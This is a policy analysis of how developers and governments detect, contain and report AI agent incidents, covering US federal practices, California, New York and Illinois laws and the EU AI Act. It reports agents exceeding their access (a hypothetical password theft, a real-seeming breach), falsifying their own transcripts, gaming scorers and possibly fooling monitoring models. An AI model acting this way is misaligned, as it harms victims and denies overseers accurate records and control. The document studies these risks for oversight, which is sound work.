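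To prepare staff, each developer should also decide in advance which signs point to a control incident or near miss and how to score its severity. The score can depend on what the agent did and how badly it affected systems inside or outside the company. In the electricity case, a developer might assign level 1 to an agent that tries the password and fails, level 2 to one that gets in, and level 3 to one that changes something on the server. Another developer could reasonably put any contact with a power company at the top level. The agencies have left severity scores for future work, so for now a company's claim that it had no severe incidents will depend on its own scale.

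The agencies also recommend drills. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, suggests drawing up a decision tree showing what staff can isolate without breaking a working service, and what harm doing nothing could cause. These questions are easy to answer for an agent in training, because no customer depends on it. But a utility that relies on an agent to balance its grid could cause a blackout by switching it off, so it should work out the answers before an incident.

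Before starting a training run, evaluation or deployment, the developer should carry out a structured risk assessment and proceed only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, according to a summary by the lawyer Frances Green in the National Law Review. This makes the rule practical for a company that starts runs every day, but developers may also be tempted to reuse an old assessment for a new, more capable model.

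Independent auditors and evaluators should test the developer's controls and monitoring. Critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use more established security firms (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). OpenAI used both kinds of organization after the Hugging Face breach, which seems sensible because a conventional security firm knows how to trace an intruder through a network but may have little experience reading thousands of pages of an agent's reasoning.

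### Detecting the agent and shutting it down

The developer should define the intended boundary for each agent and then monitor the model, the software that connects it to its tools (the harness), the machine it runs on and the network. In the electricity case, the agent logs in at 02:10. The network monitor raises no alarm because the power company's server is on the approved list. At 02:25, a second AI model that reads the agent's written reasoning flags a sentence about using someone else's password. With network monitoring alone, the developer would have noticed nothing until someone questioned why the forecasts were perfect.

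Developers can also plant canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task would touch. A fake password in the training data would have worked here. If anybody had tried to use it, staff would have known that an agent was out of bounds.

The agencies want developers to keep agents away from monitoring software and its logs, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor. An agent might, for example, write a note that causes the monitoring model to ignore the next hour of activity. This risk matters because companies depend heavily on AI monitors. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. Human review of every action is therefore unrealistic, but developers can have people attack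 the monitors, as the agencies advise, to see what gets through.

After an alert, the system should automatically stop the affected agent and pause similar ones. The developer needs a shutdown policy that covers unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or that someone tampers with. Monitor failures are easy to overlook because a monitor that has stopped working can look the same as one with nothing to report. It would also be tempting to let an expensive training run continue while an engineer investigates. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a good reason to make the first shutdown automatic.

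In the example, the system ends one run and pauses the other 39, which may not be enough to contain the problem. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that an agent often has access to several connected services, so isolating a single machine can leave other routes open. The agent in the example might have passed the password to another copy or created a second account on the server. Staff therefore have to get the password cancelled, rebuild the environment and look for hidden ways back in.

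The developer also has to save the evidence before cleaning up. The agencies' list includes the model weights, intermediate saved versions of the model, the environment and the logs, as far as investigators need them. The logs should have time stamps and resist tampering. Tampering is a practical concern because the July agents at OpenAI falsified some of their own transcripts. The developer should also keep records of actions that its controls rejected. Here, the gateway's log shows that the agent tried two other servers before it reached the one that worked. Without those failed attempts, investigators might have thought that it found the server by accident.

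Next, the team looks at the 39 paused copies. Two had also opened the file with the password, and one of those had written a plan to use it. Neither had connected to the server, so at least the one with the plan counts as a control near miss. AI tools will do much of this searching, so the agencies advise investigators to have people verify the key facts and to cross-check the results with models from a different family. A model might share the blind spots of the agent it is investigating, or excuse behaviour it would have produced itself.

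### Deciding when to restart

The developer should rebuild from weights and software it has verified, and fix or report any flaw the agent used. Staff should then check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. In the electricity case, they would remove the old permission, replay the night's events and check that the gateway now blocks the connection.

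Restarting training after an incident needs extra care, because a model learns from whatever its developer rewards. The agent that stole the missing month received an excellent score. If the developer resumed from a version saved after that score had changed the weights, the model would already have learned, to a small degree, that theft is rewarded. Punishing the agent for the sentence that revealed what it had done could be worse, because the next version might learn to leave such sentences out. The agencies call for "training-safe recovery", which means a restart that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. They are right to include this, but nobody has a reliable method for it. The safest choice is probably to go back to a version from before the incident and change the task or the scoring, although this loses some training.

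Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before the run resumes, and the company records the decision, who made it, and the remaining risk. If an OpenAI executive had been required to sign a statement of the remaining risk before the cyber tests resumed on 7 July, they might have asked how the agents had coordinated. The signature would help only if the staff who wrote the statement understood what had happened, and OpenAI's incident leaders did not understand it at that point.

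### Telling victims, government and the public

The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target. In the Hugging Face breach, that would include the Modal customer whose application the agents misused. The developer should also give the victims' response teams a timeline and transcripts. The power company most urgently needs to know whether the agent only copied data or also tried to reach anything that controls electricity, and these records would show that.

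The developer first meets its legal duties to notify the government, which may include reporting to law enforcement or CISA. In November, however, only federal civilian agencies had to file incident reports with CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. After meeting its legal duties, the developer can voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and NSA. The agencies want these reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a list of compromised machines would provide little information about the agent.

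The last of the ten practices, as The Vanguard USA describes them, is to tell the public about an incident, where appropriate, as early as feasible. This is a weak standard. Anthropic, with several cases to investigate at once, could have argued that its nine-day wait before telling the Philadelphia police met it.

The practices are voluntary but may still acquire some legal force. Green expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. She advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that courts are less likely to obtain the results. This is normal legal advice, but it works against the aim of the practices, because a company that treats its investigation as confidential legal work will be reluctant to send the findings to NIST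 or competitors. Hoefer makes a related point about candid reports. They show what engineers knew and when, which helps other developers prevent the next incident but would help a plaintiff just as much.

### Finding out why it happened

After an incident, the developer should find the root causes as well as repair the flaw that the agent used. In the electricity case, the flaw was the password, which the power company can cancel in a minute. The root causes were that nobody at the developer was responsible for removing old network permissions, the score rewarded accurate forecasts regardless of how the agent produced them, and the power company did not check the files it sent out for passwords. If the power company only cancelled the password, another agent could do the same thing with a different one.

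An investigator needs two kinds of record to get that far, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Technical records cover the agent's actions, how people used the system, and changes to its task or permissions. Organizational records cover design decisions, accepted risks, and who had authority to approve or escalate. Companies probably keep better technical records, since computers produce them automatically. But OpenAI's technical logs from 27 June could only show that agents had scanned the network, not why the on-call staff thought the run need not stop.

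AI systems also make investigations harder because they can behave differently under similar conditions. The developer could run the same model on the same task a hundred times and never see it use the password again, so clean runs are poor evidence that the model has stopped misbehaving. The replay test described above is still possible because staff feed the recorded actions to the monitors, and the model doesn't have to repeat them.

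Vendors may hold some of the evidence. *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621), published on 2 November, summarizes the discussions at NIST's May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to give notice of incidents and preserve evidence. If a cloud provider deletes its network logs after a week, a developer that discovers an incident after ten days will be too late to request them. Participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the private information in them. A sensible arrangement would keep detailed records of agents in training, where few customers are involved, and set stricter limits on the records kept from products that the public uses.

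Comparing many incidents can show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them, but only if people count and classify incidents the same way. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem. The electricity case could be recorded as one control incident with one or two near misses attached, or as several separate entries. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Counting 700 incidents would not be useful, but recording only one hides the fact that the agents coordinated.

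Classification is similarly difficult because some schemes sort incidents by cause and others by harm. A scheme based on harm would put the stolen month of data with ordinary data breaches, where the usual remedy is better passwords, while a scheme based on cause would put it with the agents in ExploitGym that tried to trick their scorer, where the remedy is better scoring. Both are useful, and Sidhu and colleagues see no problem with a database that uses several schemes at once. The AI Incident Database already hosts several, but nobody has applied any of them to all of its entries. Categories also become outdated quickly. A scheme that sorted incidents by technique before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most current incidents under "other".

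NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also intends to look at logging and how organizations share incident information. The plan sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk, so IR 8621 is more useful as a list of problems than as a set of instructions. No federal body is responsible for investigating AI incidents across companies. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member board to do this, but the board would have no power to regulate.

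### The White House task force and its reporting channel

The White House has taken a firmer tone than the three agencies. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created on 4 October, called immediate disclosure a national security duty, not an option, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. It also expects companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the statement did not specify how anyone would check compliance. A task force's statement does not create a legal duty by itself, and "immediately" does not set a deadline unless someone defines when the reporting period begins.

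On 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how laboratories should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Two days later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, who is also the director of national intelligence, described incident reporting as a central priority. He said the task force was considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations to Trump are due at the start of February 2027, 120 days after it was created. In early November, Hoefer described the government as still building the system for these reports.

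The government may end up checking what companies tell it. The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested that independent auditors could report to a company's board while officials keep the power to verify and enforce compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Such checks would address a weakness of the ten practices, under which a developer decides for itself whether an event was significant, how severe it was and whether to tell the government. Congress could act first, as one Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

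For now, the developer in the electricity case would have to work out whom to contact. It could write to the centres at NIST and NSA, use CISA's reporting form and contact the task force, but each might ask for different information. A single federal entry point, like the National Response Center for pollution and railway accidents, would save time right after an incident.

### Do the practices neglect victims and prompt injection?

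Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes is an executive at a security vendor, a type of company that sells protection to potential victims, but the complaint deserves an answer.

A developer that follows the practices will notify victims, share transcripts with them and run a channel through which they can report suspicious activity. All of these steps depend on the developer, though. The power company's security team would find no advice in the practices on how to recognize an AI agent on its server, or how to stop one that works faster than a human intruder. Hugging Face managed this by itself, but the Philadelphia police did not know there was anything to look for.

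Other federal guidance fills only part of the gap. In May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* for organizations that choose to use agents. A police department that has not chosen to use agents can still receive a false tip from one through its public web form. The objection is therefore fair for such bystanders, and a short guide for organizations that agents might reach uninvited would be useful.

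The objection about prompt injection is weaker. Suppose an attacker had hidden an instruction in the electricity data that told the agent to log in to the server. The power company would have suffered the same intrusion, yet the agencies would not treat the agent's own behaviour as the primary cause. But Raunak and Cihon list prompt injection among cybersecurity incidents, where existing guidance applies, and the task force's reporting process is supposed to cover hacks too. The two categories also call for different responses, which is a good reason to keep them separate. After a prompt injection, the developer has to find an attacker and make its agent harder to fool. A control incident involves no attacker, so the developer has to find out why its own model acted as it did.

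The distinction is hard to apply, however. At 02:25, nobody knows whether the agent acted on its own or followed a hidden instruction, and it may take days to search five years of data for one. Some cases will be mixed. The planted text might say only "find the latest figures", and the agent might then decide to use a stolen password. An adversary set the goal, but nobody instructed the agent to break in. Developers should therefore shut down the agent, save the evidence and warn the victim in the same way whatever the cause, and classify the incident only after the investigators have finished.

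## State laws on critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

The federal practices are voluntary, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". All three laws define the term the same way, and so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach under any of them.

### Who must report, and how quickly

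California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025, and its duties took effect in January 2026, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

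A developer must report critical safety incidents if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties, such as publishing a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

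| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
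| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| First annual summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

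The different starting points can change the due date considerably. Suppose an agent interferes with a hospital's equipment and slightly injures a patient. Staff stop the agent, so no danger remains. An engineer at the developer reads the logs on 1 March, and the company's lawyers conclude on 10 March that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois the report is due on 4 March, because the engineer already knew enough for a reasonable belief. California's SB 53 does not define "discovered", so the report there is due on 16 March if the company discovered the incident when the engineer read the logs, or on 25 March if discovery includes the lawyers' conclusion.

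New York's wording is also unclear because it joins two starting points with "or" without specifying which applies when they differ. The company in this example could therefore argue for 13 March. Illinois avoids this problem by using only the reasonable-belief test, which is the better rule.

The report can be very short. A developer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The statutes do not list the cause of the incident, the company's response or the date of discovery, although California's deadline depends on that date. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they do not have to.

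None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim of an incident. Members of the public can file reports, so a water utility could tell the state about an AI agent on its network. The agencies must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws, although officials may share them with other parts of government. The public gets only an annual summary with anonymized totals, and SB 53 doesn't require one until 2027. Because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, the summary may show few incidents or none. Readers could not tell from a low number whether developers had avoided serious incidents or had decided that theirs didn't qualify.

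The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but the statutes set no fine for failing to do so. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that California can fine. New York's first version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

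### Four kinds of critical safety incident

A critical safety incident is any one of four things:

| Event | Does the definition require actual harm? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without permission | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Yes |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
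| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage.

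An agent that blacked out a large city for a week might well meet this test. But the laws are meant to warn governments about dangers to the public, and they leave a large gap. In the earlier example, an agent switches off a water utility's pumps and leaves a town without water for a day. If nobody is injured, the first three categories do not apply, because the damage would be far below $1 billion. The developer would have to report the event only if the agent had also deceived it in the way the fourth category describes.

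News coverage has sometimes made the reporting duty sound broader than it is. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks and unsafe behaviour by autonomous systems as examples of what companies would have to report. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) instead described the threshold for reporting as high and reported that advocates of stricter rules wanted to lower it to cover events like the recent hacks.

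The computing threshold could also exclude some incidents. If the small Anthropic model that sent the false tip in Philadelphia took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the reporting duty would not cover anything it did. The California and Illinois laws encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but do not require it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Arnold and Llerena, whose article the Institute for Law & AI republished in July, tested the breach against each part of the definition. Only California's law was in force at the time, but their analysis applies to all three states' laws. They ruled out the first three categories because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The fourth category has several elements, and the breach had to meet all of them.

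The first condition is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, since they got around restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. Another reading is that the agents just used every available means to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

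The falsified transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reported in August strengthen the case for deception. They aren't conclusive, because the changes were small and the agents may have been trying to fool the test's scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

The behaviour must also have taken place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena considered this element arguably met. ExploitGym was an evaluation, but as far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

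The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that an agent's ability to hack by itself makes its actions potentially more harmful, but so do most improvements in AI. The breach caused no injury and limited financial loss, far less than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state could reply that the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But it would still have to show that the event made harm on that scale materially more likely. A court could reasonably decide either way.

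A report would have added very little in any case. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it found the link with Hugging Face, California's deadline for reporting it was 4 August. OpenAI publicly announced the breach on 21 July, in more detail than a short and plain statement would have needed.

### An employee who steals model weights

In a hypothetical case, an engineer copies the weights of a developer's most capable model to a portable drive, resigns and leaves the country. The security team finds out a week later. The thief has not yet run the model, and nobody has been hurt.

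The developer does not have to report this theft under any of the three laws. The first category of reportable incident covers unauthorized copying of weights, but only if death or injury results. The second requires catastrophic conduct by the model itself, and here the model did nothing. No loss of control injured anyone, and a person, not the model, deceived the developer.

If the thief later uses the model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, the theft becomes a critical safety incident. The state would then learn about the stolen weights only after the death, and perhaps not even then, because the developer would first have to discover that the attacker had used its model. An early report could have let officials warn hospitals and utilities that somebody had the model without its safeguards, which might have helped prevent the death.

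California's statute defines a critical safety incident in two ways. In the whistleblower provisions, the category for stolen weights also covers damage to or loss of property. A theft might meet that wider definition, although a developer that still has a copy of the weights has arguably not lost anything. The wider definition only helps determine which employees the law protects and does not change what the developer must report.

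The statutes also address theft through the frameworks that large developers must publish. A framework has to describe how the developer prevents insiders and outsiders from taking unreleased weights, and the state can fine a developer that does not follow its own framework. A developer that promised in its framework to tell the government about stolen weights would therefore risk a fine if it kept quiet. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because one that made no such promise would have more freedom not to report a theft.

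The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered more incidents than the amended one, which uses California's definition. It used the term "safety incident", and its examples included the theft or escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical controls, according to the National Law Review. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* also lists a model acting on its own in ways no user requested. Such an event counted if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred yet. The engineer's theft would very probably have met that test, and the Hugging Face breach would have been much easier to classify.

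### Asking for proof too early

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the laws require a developer to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the incident must be reported. The developer has to determine whether its model was deceptive and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and each question may take weeks to answer. They argue that the purpose of incident reporting is to produce this information for the government.

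The developer has the logs and is therefore in the best position to judge whether an event qualifies, but it also needs time to do so. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 37 days after it made the connection with Hugging Face. If California's 15 days begin only when a company knows that an event qualifies, a long investigation could delay the report by more than a month. The developer also decides alone whether an event meets the definition. If it concludes that an event does not, no official sees the reasoning, and people outside the company may never learn that the event took place.

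Lawmakers could avoid much of this by choosing reporting triggers that staff can check on the same day. An engineer can usually tell whether an agent has reached a computer outside its sandbox or somebody has copied the weights without permission. It takes far longer to agree on whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as reasons to report, without requiring proof of either.

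### Near misses, internal models and rulemaking

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Such an event might be unexpected, show advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. The requirement would cover theft of model weights and loss of control even when nobody is harmed.

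If the law had covered security failures like the one in the 27 June warning at OpenAI, and had allowed 72 hours to report them, a report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the on-call staff had judged the matter unimportant, so a wider legal trigger would work only if the company's own rules made on-call staff recognize incidents that meet it.

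Arnold and Llerena also want states to learn more about models that developers use internally and have not released. Under all three laws, large developers already send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarize, and Arnold and Llerena warn that companies will have a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously unless the law sets minimum requirements.

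New York's office may pass these summaries to other government bodies. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but have no similar provision for the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because the federal government would normally take the lead on a threat to national security.

Their third proposal is to let an agency adjust the details by regulation, because the events worth reporting will change as people come to understand some risks and discover others, and legislatures amend statutes slowly. New York has gone furthest in this direction. Its office can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. Whether the office could use this power to require reports of near misses is less certain.

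California's law leaves state agencies much less room to expand reporting. The Office of Emergency Services can write rules that recognize federal reporting standards, but it has no general power to extend the reporting duty. The Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of which models and companies are at the frontier, but it is not required to do so for the definition of a critical safety incident.

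*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It argues that California will need to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents, and it lists how to sort that information among the choices that will shape the law's effects for years. Sorting will matter more if the state widens the reporting duty, because officials would have to pick out the urgent reports from a larger number. Two of the writers work at GovAI, an AI governance research organization. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will sort the reports.

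### Costs and the case for narrow triggers

Business groups thought SB 53 was already too broad. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the bill would make developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", the Los Angeles Times reported. The group objected to the whole bill, including the published frameworks and risk assessments, which take far more work than an incident report.

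A stronger argument for narrow triggers is that a duty backed by fines should be predictable. "Anything unexpected" would be a poor legal test because models often surprise their developers, and companies afraid of a penalty might report every odd result to a small state office. A law with wider triggers also might not have passed. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and CalMatters describes SB 53 as a compromise that favoured transparency over regulatory control.

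Arnold and Llerena answer the cost objection by varying the reporting burden with the type of event. Lawmakers could require short reports for many kinds of incident and more demanding disclosures for only a narrow group. Most events could go into periodic reports, and the law could allow companies to anonymize and combine them. For emergencies, Arnold and Llerena favour phased reports, as do Wei and Heim.

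This answer is convincing for reports to the state but less so for notifying victims. Arnold and Llerena suggest that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow more relaxed deadlines, but a company whose access keys have been stolen needs to know the same day. A law with relaxed deadlines for government reports should therefore set a separate, much shorter deadline for telling those affected.

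California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and a developer that reports within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one has occurred will meet the normal deadline in all three states. It would mainly have to send the same report to four offices, so there is little basis for the complaint that the laws create a confusing patchwork, at least for incident reports. The laws differ more in scope. New York's covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's SB 53 has no such express limit and may apply to developers elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

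### Federal standards and preemption

Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and said they preferred uniform federal rules. Anthropic supported the bill, though its co-founder Jack Clark also said federal standards were essential to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to The San Francisco Standard.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A defence contract that forbids a company to disclose incidents on a classified system might therefore remove its duty to report those incidents to California.

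IAPP reports that the White House has issued an executive order to limit the effect of state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The order does not repeal those laws, so developers still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

The three states' laws also provide for recognizing federal standards. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom about letting companies comply with state law through federal and international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 53 allows this for federal standards but not for international ones. If California's emergency office recognizes a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own, a developer can follow that standard instead. New York offers the same choice but requires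 a copy of each report. Illinois will recognize a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits.

Federal guidance can qualify as well as federal law, but the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October would probably not count as equivalent in California. Although they cover many events that SB 53 leaves out, they are voluntary and have no deadline comparable to SB 53's 15 days. If a state did recognize them, a company that chose to comply through them would violate state law if it failed to follow them.

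### California's plans to widen the duty

In September 2026, after the agent incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November. According to CalMatters, he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacks. The state's Government Operations Agency published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on the deadline, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Four outside experts advised on the response.

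The agency recommended that developers report more kinds of incidents, and report them within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would also need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and state officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). A developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would stay in effect during the challenge. After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

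These powers would make incident reports more useful, because officials need to know a model is out of control before they can order it shut down. They would also make reporting riskier for the company, since an honest report could lead the state to shut down its most valuable product. The recommendations partly address this by limiting orders to cases with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control.

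Independent auditors would give the state another source of information. The agency proposed that California license them and consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. An auditor chosen by the state would have less reason to overlook an incident that a company had not reported.

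The 48-hour deadline is shorter than Arnold and Llerena advise for most events. It would be workable if the first report stayed as short as it is now, but not if the state also required developers to explain the cause. A short deadline would not help with incidents that the developer has not yet noticed, as in Philadelphia. Someone in California would also still have to pass each report on to the victim.

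None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra will have succeeded Newsom as governor by the time many of those bills come to a vote. The same week Newsom released the recommendations, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The state may obtain far more detail through the lawsuit than SB 53 would have required in a report, but the lawsuit will probably take much longer.

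## Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains two duties to report a "serious incident". They bind different companies, and so far only the duty on model developers has practical effect. A developer that follows the official Code of Practice would probably have five days to report an engineer's theft of model weights, even if the theft harmed nobody. The California, New York and Illinois laws do not require developers to report such a theft.

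### Articles 55 and 73

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has applied to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act's definition, quoted in *Article 55* from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law, the risk must come from the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The law presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The European Commission is reviewing that figure, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Developers report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

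Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally to the authority of the country where the incident happened. High-risk systems are finished AI systems for uses that the Act treats as dangerous. They include safety components of critical infrastructure, such as software that keeps the pressure in a water network within safe limits.

The EU originally planned to apply Article 73 from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. Article 73 concerns only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect before December 2027. If a frontier model seriously damages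 a substation before that date, the model's developer may report it to the AI Office, but the company that built the control software will probably have no duty under the Act to report.

Article 55 requires developers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted by independent experts as part of a voluntary code, fills in the details. Article 55 still applies to a developer that does not follow the code, and requires it to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

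### Deadlines by type of harm

The Code sets a deadline for each type of harm, and most of them match Article 73.

| Harm | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
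| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days (2 for a "widespread infringement") |

A ruined power plant requires a faster report than a death, probably because an infrastructure failure can spread before officials learn of it. But a death can also be the first of several, for example if the same model advises other hospitals. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger handles that case better, and the Code has no equivalent.

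Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found the probable link to its agents on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July would not have started the period, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

This would reward companies that avoid finding out about incidents, so the Code also requires developers to look for them. They must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell customers and other outsiders how to report a problem. A developer that took this requirement seriously might have searched its own logs on 16 July after reading about an attack by an unidentified AI agent.

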